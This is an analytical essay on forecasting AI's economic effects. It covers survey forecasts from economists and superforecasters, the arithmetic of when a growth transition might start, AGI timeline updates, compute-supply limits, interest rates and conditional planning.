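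One reply is that AI able to replace workers could also do much of the work of adopting AI. Factory owners in 1900 needed engineers to redesign their buildings, whereas a new company could use AI for its design, accounting and management from the first day. The company would still need licences, customers and electricity, so using AI this way would shorten the delay but not remove it.

Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that regulation could hold back such a profitable technology for decades. England banned the export of industrial machines and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers took both abroad from the 1780s to the 1840s. The comparison is imperfect because those laws were meant to keep technology in one country, while most rules about AI in hospitals or courts are meant to limit its use there.

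Slow adoption would not necessarily prevent a rapid transition either. Erdil and Besiroglu describe a scenario in which output rises 10,000-fold over 80 years, which they consider too slow to be explosive. Even then, output would grow about 12% a year, faster than South Korea's did.

### What economists expected in early 2026

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public to forecast the American economy under different assumptions about AI. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents eight hours on average.

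Participants first estimated the probability of each of three scenarios for AI in 2030. The scenarios described what AI could do as cheaply and reliably as a person, not how widely people would use it.

| Scenario | Examples of what AI can do by 2030 | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of freelance programming jobs that take a person a day; unload dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% |
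| Moderate | Almost all programming jobs that take five days; drive taxis anywhere a person can | 47.4% |
| Rapid | Most cognitive and physical tasks better than people; years of research in months or days | 14.0% |

Economists disagreed considerably about these probabilities. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more.

Participants then forecast the economy, both overall and assuming each scenario came true. All four groups' median forecasts for growth in 2025–2029 were between 2.4% and 2.5% a year. The next table gives medians for later years.

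| Group | Growth in 2045–2049, overall | Growth in 2045–2049, rapid scenario | Labour force participation in 2050, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 55.0% |
| AI specialists | 3.0% | 5.3% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 57.7% |

Labour force participation, the share of adults working or looking for work, was about 62% in early 2026. Economists expected it to fall to 59.2% by 2050 even if AI progressed slowly, mainly because the population is ageing. AI therefore accounts for a little over four points of the seven-point fall they expected if AI progressed rapidly.

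The economists were very unsure about the rapid scenario. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, their median 80% range was 1% to 7% for annual growth in the late 2040s and 45.5% to 61% for labour force participation.

The rapid scenario comes close to the conditions under which growth models predict explosive growth, yet economists expected growth in the late 2040s to be only one percentage point higher. Their most common reason was that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and political conflict. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect modest growth in 2030 but a weaker one for the late 2040s, when firms would have had over fifteen years to adopt machines that were already as cheap as people. For growth to stay that low, weak links or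 political obstacles would probably have to persist.

The survey may also have pulled the forecasts towards past trends, because it prominently displayed historical data beside the questions. Only about 3% of the invited experts completed it, and only two of the 69 economists came from the group chosen for being well known. Karger and colleagues adjusted the economists' results for experience and location, which made little difference, but those who declined may have differed in other ways.

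### Disagreement about AI and about economics

People could disagree about future growth because they disagree about how AI will develop or about what effects the same AI would have. Cunningham argued in 2025 that they mostly disagree about how AI will develop. Karger and colleagues tested this claim by dividing the variance in economists' growth forecasts for 2030 into four parts.

| Source of variance | Share |
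|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Economists therefore disagreed far more about the effects of AI than about its progress. Each economist's own uncertainty was much larger than either disagreement. The results for 2050 were similar.

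However, the test probably understates disagreement about AI. Karger and colleagues had to combine the slow and moderate scenarios because they had asked for ranges only for the overall forecast and the rapid scenario. Two economists who disagree about whether progress will be slow or moderate can therefore appear to disagree about economics. The rapid scenario also has no upper limit, so one person may have imagined AI that barely qualifies while another imagined something much more powerful. Karger and colleagues accept that such differences could matter but think the effect was small, because the written explanations suggest that most people understood the scenarios in broadly the same way.

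### The American economy so far

Up to early 2026, American economic figures showed heavy investment in AI but no clear change in growth. Output grew by an average of 2.4% a year from 2021 to 2025, and output per hour worked by about 1.9%. Workers received about 55.5% of economic output in 2025. Karger and colleagues cite an estimate that five large technology companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, made $448 billion in capital investments that year, about 1.5% of American output.

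Investment on that scale makes any later rise in growth harder to interpret. Building a data centre adds to output during construction, whether or not its AI ever makes anyone more productive. A few quarters of fast growth during a building boom could therefore be followed by either an economic transition or disappointing returns on the investment.

Evidence about jobs is also mixed. One study that Karger and colleagues discuss found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. Another found a similar fall in Denmark, but the fall was not closely linked to whether employers had adopted AI, so something else may explain at least part of it.

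These figures don't settle whether AI will cause explosive growth or weak links will keep growth slow. Models of explosive growth predict acceleration only once AI can replace most labour. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, an economy that eventually automates everything is indistinguishable for 75 years from one in which people always do some of the work.

Normal year-to-year variation in growth makes the test even harder. In the rapid scenario, economists forecast 3.3% growth for 2025–2029, compared with 2.5% overall. If yearly growth has a standard deviation of three percentage points, distinguishing those two averages would take about 56 years of data.

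Data from inside AI companies could be more informative. Cunningham and colleagues ask these companies to publish how quickly their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people and computing, and what share of technical advances AI produces. These figures would show whether AI research was approaching self-sustaining acceleration, possibly well before national statistics showed any change.

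## How a sudden shift would divide change between the 2030s and the 2040s

Even if AI companies published all those figures, nobody could yet use them to predict reliably when a rapid economic transition would start. Two forecasters who agree that the transition is coming, and on how fast the economy will then grow, can still give completely different descriptions of 2040 if they disagree about when it will start.

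### Output with an early or late onset

Assume that an economy grows by 2% a year before the onset of a transition and by 15% a year afterwards, and set its output in 2030 at 1. If the onset is in 2032, the economy has two ordinary years and eight fast ones by 2040, so its output is 1.02² × 1.15⁸, or about 3.2. The table repeats the calculation for other dates and for a milder transition to 5% growth. (These inputs are assumptions that keep the arithmetic simple, not forecasts.)

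| | 2040, 15% growth | 2050, 15% growth | 2040, 5% growth | 2050, 5% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No transition | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Onset in 2032 | 3.2 | 12.9 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Onset in 2042 | 1.2 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 1.9 |

If annual growth jumps from 2% to 15% in 2032, the 2030s contain as much growth as 58 years at 2%. If the jump comes in 2042 instead, the 2030s contain only ten years' worth, and the 2040s contain 58. Each year of delay replaces a year of 15% growth with a year of 2% growth, which lowers output at every later date by about 11%. A ten-year delay therefore lowers output in 2050 by 70%.

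The growth rate after onset matters too. If it were 10% instead of 15%, an onset in 2032 would give an output of 2.2 in 2040. The rate would not affect output in 2040 if onset came in 2042. Someone who knew the rate would be 15%, but didn't know the onset date, still couldn't say whether output in 2040 would be 1.2 or 3.2.

Averaging the three cases does not help. If they are equally likely, average output in 2040 is about 1.9, which occurs in none of them. A government that planned for 1.9 would expect an economy about 50% too large in two cases and 40% too small in the third.

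The onset date matters less if the transition is milder. With 5% growth after onset, each year of delay lowers output in 2050 by about 3%, and a ten-year delay lowers it by a quarter. If a forecaster failed to predict an onset in 2032, the economy in 2040 would be only about a quarter larger than they expected.

Growth would probably rise gradually. Suppose it climbs steadily from 2% to 15% over the ten years after 2032. Output in 2040 would then be about 1.9 times its 2030 level, roughly what it would be if growth had jumped straight to 15% in 2036. A gradual rise therefore has much the same effect on the 2030s as a delayed jump.

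### When one technology arrives

The same reasoning applies to a single invention. Suppose a technology needs twenty more years of ordinary research from 2030, so it would normally arrive in 2050. If research speeds up by a factor of k in year s, and u of the remaining years are trials that nobody can shorten, it arrives in

s + (20 − (s − 2030) − u)/k + u

With k = 5, this gives:

| Trials that nobody can shorten | Research speeds up in 2034 | Research speeds up in 2044 |
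|---|---|---|
| None | 2037 | 2045 |
| One year | 2038 | 2046 |
| Five years | 2041 | 2049 |

In each row, delaying the speedup by ten years delays the technology by eight. The trials also greatly limit how much a speedup can help. If they take five years, even infinitely fast research from 2034 could not deliver the technology before 2039, and a speedup in 2044 brings it forward by only about a year.

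A sudden speedup would bring forward the technologies that look most distant by the most years. If it came in 2034, a technology that ordinary research would deliver in 2100 would arrive in 2047, provided nothing delayed it. Forecasters don't know when a speedup would come, so they can't tell whether a list of inventions for the 2040s should include any that nobody now expects this century.

### A century of progress in a decade

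Some writers expect a speedup larger than fivefold. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI is more likely than not to produce a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years, unless people agree to slow it down. They imagine compressing the century after 1925 into a decade, which would put the first Moon landing in mid-1929. If the same acceleration had started in 1935, the landing would have come in 1938.

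They compare the research effort needed to fit a century of progress into a decade with the effort AI could supply. They calculate that total research effort would have to grow at least 600-fold over the decade, because ideas get harder to find and researchers working at the same time often duplicate one another's work. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, or about 50% in ten years. In their cautious case, AI first matches the combined effort of human researchers, and then better algorithms and more chips multiply its effort by five each year, or by about ten million over a decade.

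They raise the required increase to 10,000-fold because research also needs experiments and equipment. That still leaves a margin of about a thousandfold. But the allowance is a guess, and it assumes that enough extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. More researchers could not shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that total progress depends on the average across fields. Mathematics and computer science could advance quickly even if medicine made no progress, and simulations and better-designed experiments would help elsewhere. This is a good defence of their claim about total progress, but it is less help in predicting when a particular drug or reactor will be ready, because an average of a century's progress across all fields could include almost none in that one.

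Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2024), makes a narrower claim about biology in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He guesses that AI more capable than Nobel laureates in most fields would deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. He argues that more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, and that clever people could often have made these discoveries earlier. For example, the gene-editing method CRISPR uses part of a bacterial immune system known since the 1980s, but it took about 25 years for anyone to realise it could be used for general gene editing.

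Amodei doubts that AI could deliver a hundred years of progress in one, because experiments take time and each often depends on the result of the last. But he thinks clinical trials could be much shorter. Many are slow because the drug barely works, so researchers need many patients to detect a benefit. Regulators approved the COVID vaccines in nine months, and he thinks about a year from start to finish is realistic for a drug that works very well. That would put many medicines in the one-year row of the table. Drugs against ageing are harder to test quickly unless researchers find a reliable early measure, because their effects take decades to appear.

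Critics question whether more intelligence would achieve so much. The AI researcher François Chollet, quoted by the economics blog Noahpinion, compares intelligence to the roundness of a ball, which can improve only slightly once the ball is nearly round. Even if he is right, this weakens MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument less than it might, because they rely mostly on the number of AI researchers rather than on how brilliant each one is. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a sceptical history of technology prediction, suggests that people may have already made the easiest inventions. MacAskill and Moorhouse's calculation accounts for ideas getting harder to find, so the disagreement is about how much harder they will get.

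MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably match human research effort by 2045, and perhaps much sooner. A decade containing a century's worth of technological progress could therefore be almost over by 2040 or not yet have begun.

### The newest dates

Forecasters mostly publish dates for AI capabilities and not for a lasting jump in economic growth, so the available forecasts are only proxies for onset. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has updated its dates most often. It uses three milestones:

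- An *automated coder* is AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.
- A *superhuman AI researcher* is AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the best human researchers without AI.
- A *top-expert-dominating AI* is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

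The project's December 2025 model postponed its central dates from 2027 to May 2031 for an automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, Isshiki reported in the Japanese trade-press article *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*. He attributes the delay to a fuller treatment of physical limits such as electricity, chips and data-centre construction. By February 2026, the forecasters expected AGI between 2029 and 2032, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026).

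The dates then moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues moved their date for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027 and gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

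METR's report on Anthropic influenced Lifland and colleagues more than anything else. METR estimated that work there had sped up by a factor of about two, said anything from 1.3 to 3 would not be surprising, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated an AI-driven speedup of 1.7, but it could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.5, so their forecasts depend heavily on a rough number. They checked it against several other methods, most of which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, but those methods use overlapping evidence, some of it from AI companies' own staff.

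The LEAP expert panel expects much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as AI on sale that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. If that happened, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a slightly earlier median year of 2047.

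Multiplying the experts' answers together gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050. The same experts seemed to expect more from AI when asked about its importance, giving an average 35% chance that by 2040 it would matter at least as much as agriculture did. Either they think AI could matter that much without meeting the definition of AGI, or they have not reconciled the two answers. Panellists who had also answered in 2025 had raised their estimates of AI's importance, and superforecasters had raised theirs more than experts had.

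| Forecast | What it dates | Older forecast | Newest forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 (April 2026) |
| Lifland | Automated coder | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 (April 2026) |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo: 50% before 2029 (August 2026) | Probably 2027 (November 2026) |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can do all white-collar work | | 35–65% before 2028 (November 2026) |
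| LEAP experts | AGI | | 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 (spring 2026) |

Models based on computing power have moved even further. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra that gave a median date of about 2050 for AGI. Newer versions of the approach, with updated data, give about 2030. The approach assumes that AGI will arrive once computers match the brain's computing power, but nobody has shown that it will.

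The AI Futures Project's central dates moved about four years later during 2025, then earlier by at least as much during 2026. It is reasonable to revise a forecast as evidence arrives, but two swings that large in twenty months suggest that any single year the project publishes could easily move by several more years.

Someone could forecast the technology perfectly and still put the economic change in the wrong decade, because the start date also depends on how long adoption takes. If AI can do nearly all office work by 2029 and growth jumps two years later, most of the change comes in the 2030s. If firms, regulators and builders instead take thirteen years to respond, the transition begins in 2042.

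### Whether the yearly chance peaks around 2030

The calculations so far have used a constant hazard rate. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a guide Todd wrote in 2025 and updated in October 2026, argues that the chance of reaching AGI should be highest in the next few years and then fall.

AI progress depends partly on computing power, and the amount available for AI currently triples every year. This growth has been possible partly because TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes all the leading AI chips, has shifted its most advanced factories from phone chips to AI chips. AI already takes around half of that capacity. When it takes nearly all of it, supply can grow only as fast as TSMC builds new factories, which need machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

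80,000 Hours suggests that ASML might be able to support only 20% more chips a year from 2029. If each chip also improves by 30% a year, computing power would grow about 1.6-fold a year (1.2 × 1.3) and take about two and a half years to triple, instead of one. Electricity could also be a limit, since AI chips are on course to use at least 4% of American electricity by 2028, and ten times as many would need 40%. Companies may also run out of talented researchers to hire. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 in early 2025, and it cannot keep growing tenfold every four years for long.

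Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate the effect of such a slowdown in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They use METR's *time horizon*, the length of software task that AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. They assume that better algorithms come mainly from experiments, which also need computing power. In their model, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of computing power. With the figures from 80,000 Hours, two years of progress would then take about five.

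OpenAI's own spending projections imply that computing power will grow more slowly from about 2028. With that slowdown, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay for 80% reliability would be seven years, because AI would reach that harder milestone later and so go through more years of slow growth first.

Whitfill and colleagues tested their model on only two families of AI models, where it fitted reasonably well, with some sign of levelling off at the largest sizes. They also assume that AI researchers cannot speed up progress without more computing power, whereas the AI Futures Project expects that they will. AI has also improved faster than their trend, in which the time horizon doubled every seven months. 80,000 Hours puts the doubling time since 2024 at about four months. At that pace, AI would complete month-long tasks with 80%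 reliability in 2028, before most of the slowdown began.

So either AI takes over enough research by about 2028–2032 to keep progress going, or progress slows and the yearly chance falls. Todd very roughly estimates a 40% chance that AI has transformative effects within a few years, a 30% chance that this happens somewhat later but before 2036, and a 30% chance of everything else. He says these numbers can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day.

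Two scenarios illustrate how a peak in the chance of a transition would affect the two decades. In the first, the chance is a constant 5% a year. In the second, it is 10% a year until the end of 2034 and 3% a year afterwards. Both assume that no transition has begun by 2030.

| | Constant 5% | Early peak |
|---|---|---|
| *Seen from 2030* | | |
| Onset in the 2030s | 40% | 49% |
| Onset in the 2040s | 24% | 13% |
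| Neither | 36% | 37% |
| *If nothing has happened by 2035* | | |
| Onset in 2035–2039 | 23% | 14% |
| Onset in the 2040s | 31% | 23% |
| Neither | 46% | 63% |

Under both assumptions, if the early 2030s are quiet, a transition in the 2040s becomes more likely than it looked in 2030, and more likely than one in the rest of the 2030s. But the chance of no transition before 2050 changes more, rising from 37% to 63% with an early peak. Anyone who accepts the computing argument should therefore react to a quiet early 2030s mostly by doubting that a transition will come before 2050, and only partly by expecting it in the 2040s instead.

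AI companies may overcome the limits on computing power. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that if AI were earning trillions of dollars, companies could afford to pay several times as much for electricity and build far more chip factories. TSMC has spent only about $150 billion on factories and equipment in the past five years. Researchers have also found a major new way to improve AI every year or two, and a future one could need less computing power.

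LEAP's answers imply a yearly chance of AGI of about 1.6% until 2039, rising to about 2.6% in the 2040s, so the experts evidently do not expect a peak around 2030. They may not have considered the limits on chips. A panel would also produce a spread-out forecast if its members agreed only that the date is uncertain.

The delay before firms adopt new technology further weakens the link between computing power and the start of an economic transition. If firms take ten years to respond, and new capabilities are most likely to arrive around 2030, the transition could be most likely to start around 2040. The argument therefore supports an early peak for AI research much better than for economic growth.

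### Ordinary growth is a forecast too

Planning for ordinary growth until 2046 because all these dates seem unreliable would also mean relying on a confident twenty-year forecast. Some projections of small effects extend beyond any of the dates above. Karger and colleagues cite one, based on the Wharton budget model, in which AI raises output by 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. They also cite a model of an economy with AGI in which productivity could grow by more than 18% a year. Nobody has a record of fifty-year forecasts that would justify giving the first projection to two significant figures or having much confidence in the second.

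Forecasters can avoid this problem by choosing a shorter horizon. *Making AI Inevitable* notes that Acemoglu deliberately limited his estimate of AI's effects to ten years and was sceptical of anyone who looked further. That is reasonable for an economist, but a pension fund has to use some growth rate for 2046, and people usually take theirs from official long-run forecasts of about 1.7% a year.

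Ordinary growth still deserves more trust than any particular onset date, because it has been the right forecast for rich countries over most twenty-year periods since 1870. But it is a mistake to treat the most likely outcome as nearly certain. If a transition has a 1% chance of starting each year from 2030, there is an 82% chance that ordinary growth lasts until 2050. Yet if output grows 15% a year after onset, the 18% chance of a transition raises average output in 2050, across all possible outcomes, by two thirds, from 1.5 to about 2.5 times the 2030 level.

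This calculation assumes very fast growth, and it could justify worrying about almost anything with a large enough effect. But it does show why a planner who thinks a transition is unlikely might still want to prepare for one.

### What interest rates imply

Bond prices offer a forecast from people with money at stake. In the standard textbook account, people who expect to be much richer in future have less reason to save and more reason to borrow now, which pushes interest rates up:

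r = ρ + γg

Here r is the interest rate after inflation, g is expected growth in consumption, ρ measures impatience, and γ measures how quickly extra money becomes less valuable as people get richer. If ρ is 1% and γ is 1, steady growth of 2% implies an interest rate of 3%, and steady growth of 15% implies a rate of 16%.

When the onset date is uncertain, investors have to average over the possible dates. With γ at 1, a payment in twenty years is worth half as much to someone who will be twice as rich by then. Suppose again that growth jumps from 2% to 15% at onset. A 1% yearly chance of onset raises the yield on a twenty-year bond by about 0.6 percentage points, and a 5% yearly chance raises it by about 3 points.

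In 2025, long-term inflation-protected US government bonds yielded roughly 2.5%. That is close to the yield the formula gives for ordinary growth, and well below the yield of about 6% it gives for a 5% chance each year that a transition begins. Bond investors as a group did not seem to expect a transition soon.

This evidence is useful but weaker than it looks. If γ were 2, the formula would imply a rate of 5% even with ordinary growth, so it does not match actual yields closely enough to be used to detect a small chance of a transition. A difference of 0.6 points could easily come from government borrowing or central-bank policy. Corporate borrowing to build data centres can also raise interest rates, whether or not the data centres speed up growth.

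Investors who expect a transition may have little reason to bet against bonds, since they might have to wait many years to be proved right and could buy shares in chip makers instead. Bond investors also have no special knowledge of AI. They may be assuming ordinary growth for the same reason as everyone else, in which case bond prices would not be an independent check on the usual forecast.

### Planning without a date

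A planner can avoid some of these problems by asking for conditional forecasts, which describe what would follow if a stated event occurred. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* includes conditional forecasts of deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, which killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. Experts' median forecast for 2050 was 1.65 million deaths if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid.

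These numbers are useful to a health ministry that does not know which scenario will happen. The panel also seems to expect a much slower effect than Amodei, who thinks powerful AI could make nearly all natural infectious disease reliably preventable and treatable within five to ten years. Delivery may explain part of the gap, since a medicine can exist for decades before it reaches everyone who needs it. The main drawback of conditional forecasts is that researchers can score only the one whose condition comes true.

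Scenarios also go out of date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes four types of scenario for 2030, which the OECD judged plausible. In the slowest, AI stops improving after 2025. AI's results in mathematics during 2026 have already ruled that out, although progress could still stall later.

Early indicators can show which scenario is coming, but they help only if they leave enough time to act. Given normal variation, a jump in annual growth from 2% to 15% would stand out in national statistics within a year, while a jump to 5% would take about four. If growth jumped to 15% in 2032 and a country waited for that evidence before starting a power station that takes eight years to build, the station would open in 2041, when output would already be more than three and a half times its 2030 level. Choosing the site and getting permits in advance could save several of those years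 and would cost far less than building the station.

Measures closer to AI could give more warning. The leading AI companies' revenue has more than tripled annually for over four years. 80,000 Hours calculates that the same growth would take it from about $100 billion a year now to about $10 trillion around 2030, just under a tenth of world output. Revenue on that scale would show up in the national accounts, though some of it would replace other spending. If revenue growth slowed sharply at a few hundred billion dollars, the shift would look much less likely to start in the early 2030s.

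An indicator also needs a threshold. The AI Futures Project originally used METR's time horizon to predict when AI would automate coding. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues added two measures, how much AI speeds up programmers and how much revenue it earns, partly because nobody knew what time horizon would be long enough. A planner who watches AI revenue has the same problem, and would do better to choose a figure now, such as $1 trillion a year, and decide what to do when companies reach it.
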